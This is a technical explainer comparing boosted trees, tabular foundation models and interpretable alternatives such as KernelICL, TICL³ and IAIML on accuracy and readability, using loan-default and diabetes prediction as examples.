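### Where boosted trees still win

Boosted trees remain ahead on some kinds of table. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* discusses TabBench V2, a benchmark of 189 classification tasks with up to 150,000 rows. Recent foundation models won about 83 percent of the time. The benchmark's creators summarised the results in a small decision tree, which gives this advice:

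- For tables with fewer than 44,000 rows and fewer than 15 percent categorical columns, use a foundation model.
- For smaller tables with more categorical columns, use boosted trees.
- For larger tables with two classes, use boosted trees.
- For larger tables with many or unbalanced classes, use a tuned neural network.

Other results conflict with parts of this advice. In Kalelioğlu's test, foundation models did best on mixed tables of every size, but the boosted trees were untuned and no table had more than 48,800 rows. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues report that TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours, on tables with up to a million rows and 200 columns. The choice of tables probably explains some of the disagreement. Boosted trees also need much less computing power. XGBoost took 0.3 seconds per round of Kalelioğlu's cross-validation on an ordinary processor, while LimiX-2 took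 112 seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

These comparisons mostly use IID ("independent and identically distributed") data, which can fairly be split at random into training and test cases. A lender's data often isn't like this, because the lender trains on past applicants and predicts for future ones, whose incomes and debts may differ. After Erickson and colleagues applied all their other criteria, 119 datasets remained, but 68 of those needed to be split by time or by group, so the leaderboard's first version left them out.

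*Beyond IID* (2026) examines how well tabular foundation models generalize outside this setting. TabArena now has leaderboards for "IID and beyond" and a second collection of results called BeyondArena. Until a lender has tested models on its own later applicants, a lead of 400 Elo points on randomly divided tables is weak evidence that the same model will be ahead for those applicants.

### A single tree's distance from the top

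TabArena's original line-up leaves out single decision trees. Older benchmarks can't supply the missing comparison because they lack the strongest current models. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compares 19 algorithms, with up to 30 settings each, on 176 datasets, but it came two years before the second version of TabPFN. Only 13 of its datasets would meet TabArena's selection criteria.

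By a rough estimate, a single tree is about four to six percentage points less accurate than the best opaque model. This estimate adds the gap between a single tree and a random forest to the gap between a forest and the best model. Miftachov and colleagues tested 14 models on 55 two-class datasets. The forest was right 80.7 percent of the time and the best model, an ensemble version of the foundation model TabICL, 83.3 percent, a difference of 2.6 points. In Breiman's comparison, a single tree was 1.1 points less accurate than a forest on diabetes and 3.0 points less accurate on breast cancer.

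The sum combines gaps from different datasets and could be too high or too low. Miftachov and colleagues ran the forest with default settings, so a tuned forest would be closer to the best model. Nine of their 55 datasets consist of exchange rates, which are so hard to predict that all models may do almost equally badly. An optimal tree could recover a point or two of the accuracy a greedy one loses, but Breiman's trees had no strict size limit, and a tree small enough to read could be less accurate than his. On the diabetes data the total loss is probably nearer two points, because a tuned forest's AUROC in TabArena was only 0.010 below the best opaque model's.

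The tuned forest was 502 Elo points behind TabPFN-3 in June 2026, so it should lose about 95 percent of comparisons with it, and a small tree should lose even more. A lender would care more about whether being able to read the tree is worth the four to six extra mistakes per hundred applicants.

### Predicting from visible cases

Some researchers try to keep the accuracy of a foundation model while making part of it readable. Miftachov and colleagues' KernelICL replaces the last step of TabICL with a weighted average of the training outcomes. Suppose the prediction for a new loan applicant puts weights of 0.4 on past applicant E, 0.3 on H, 0.2 on F and 0.1 on C. E and H repaid, and F and C defaulted, so the predicted probability of default is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the lender can look up all four applicants behind it.

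TabICL turns every row into a list of 512 numbers. KernelICL places the new applicant and the past ones in the same space and gives closer applicants more weight. In one version, the weight falls smoothly with distance. In another, the nearest k applicants get equal weight and the rest get none.

On the 55 datasets, these versions were right 82.9 and 82.8 percent of the time, within about half a point of TabICL. But the number of cases behind each prediction was usually far too large to inspect. Miftachov and colleagues measure it by perplexity, which is

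exp(−Σ w × log w),

where the sum runs over the weights w. Five equal weights give a perplexity of 5, and the four weights in the loan example give about 3.6. For the nearest-neighbour version, the average perplexity was 11.9 percent of the training cases. On a table with 10,000 of them, that is roughly 1,200 cases per prediction.

Limiting the model to five neighbours lets a person look at every case, but it lowers accuracy to 81.3 percent, about two points below TabICL and about the same as CatBoost with default settings. On the diabetes data, the five neighbours the model chose had glucose levels and body mass indexes much closer to the patient's than the neighbours chosen by ordinary distance. It classified 75.3 percent of the 154 test patients correctly instead of 68.8 percent, a difference of ten people.

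A small tree also predicts from past cases, because each leaf uses the outcomes of the training cases that reached it. Unlike KernelICL, though, the tree has readable questions that show why those cases belong together. A leaf with 100 applicants has a perplexity of 100, but nobody has to inspect them one by one if they all have incomes below 30,000. KernelICL shows which applicants it treated as similar, but the reason for the similarity is hidden in the 512 numbers. A rejected applicant could see that people who defaulted had influenced the decision, but not what they themselves would need to change.

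### A separate formula for each case

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes TICL³, a program that uses a foundation model to produce a weighted sum of features for each new case. TICL³ first fits one weighted sum to the foundation model's predictions for the whole training set. For each new case, it finds the training rows with the most similar representations in the foundation model and fits a second weighted sum to the first one's errors on those rows. It adds the two together to make the prediction.

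In 386 benchmark tests, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them. The score is exactly the sum of a baseline and each feature's contribution, which is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The program then limits the scores to between 0 and 1 and rescales them into probabilities. Rudin's objection to imitations of an opaque model does not apply, because this formula itself makes the predictions.

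However, the formula is reliable only for the case it was made for. If an applicant's income has a weight of −0.01 per thousand in the formula for default, the applicant might conclude that earning 5,000 more would lower the score by 0.05. But with a different income, the program could pick different training rows and fit different weights. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't explain how features affect the choice of rows or the fitted weights. A regulator would have a similar problem, because 10,000 applicants would have 10,000 formulas. With a small tree, the applicant can follow the changed income through the same questions and see the new prediction.

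### A limit on the number of parts

Other methods produce one model for everybody. Miftachov and colleagues mention GAMformer, a foundation model that produces one curve per feature in a single pass, so a person can read the result like an EBM without pair terms.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* introduces IAIML, a model with a preset limit on its total number of parts. The parts are features, simple patterns of feature values, and terms for pairs of features, and logistic regression gives each one a weight. To find useful pairs, the program calculates how much information two features together give about the class and subtracts what each gives alone. On the two-by-two chessboard, x and y each give no information alone but together give the one bit needed to determine the class, so the pair gets the highest possible score.

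Across the paper's 40 datasets, IAIML's average AUROC was within 0.014 of that of tuned boosted trees, and IAIML used 14 to 28 times fewer parts. It beat all the other methods on datasets where pairs of features mattered a lot and single features very little. It did worse when the outcome depended on three or more features acting together, which a tree of depth three can express.

IAIML comes closest to the transparency of a tree, since the whole model is a fixed list that a regulator could read before anyone applies for a loan. But to check one decision, a person has to find every part that applies to the applicant and add up the weights, while with a tree they need only the answers along one path. IAIML also used about as many parts as RuleFit, so its list can be about as long as a full tree of depth six.
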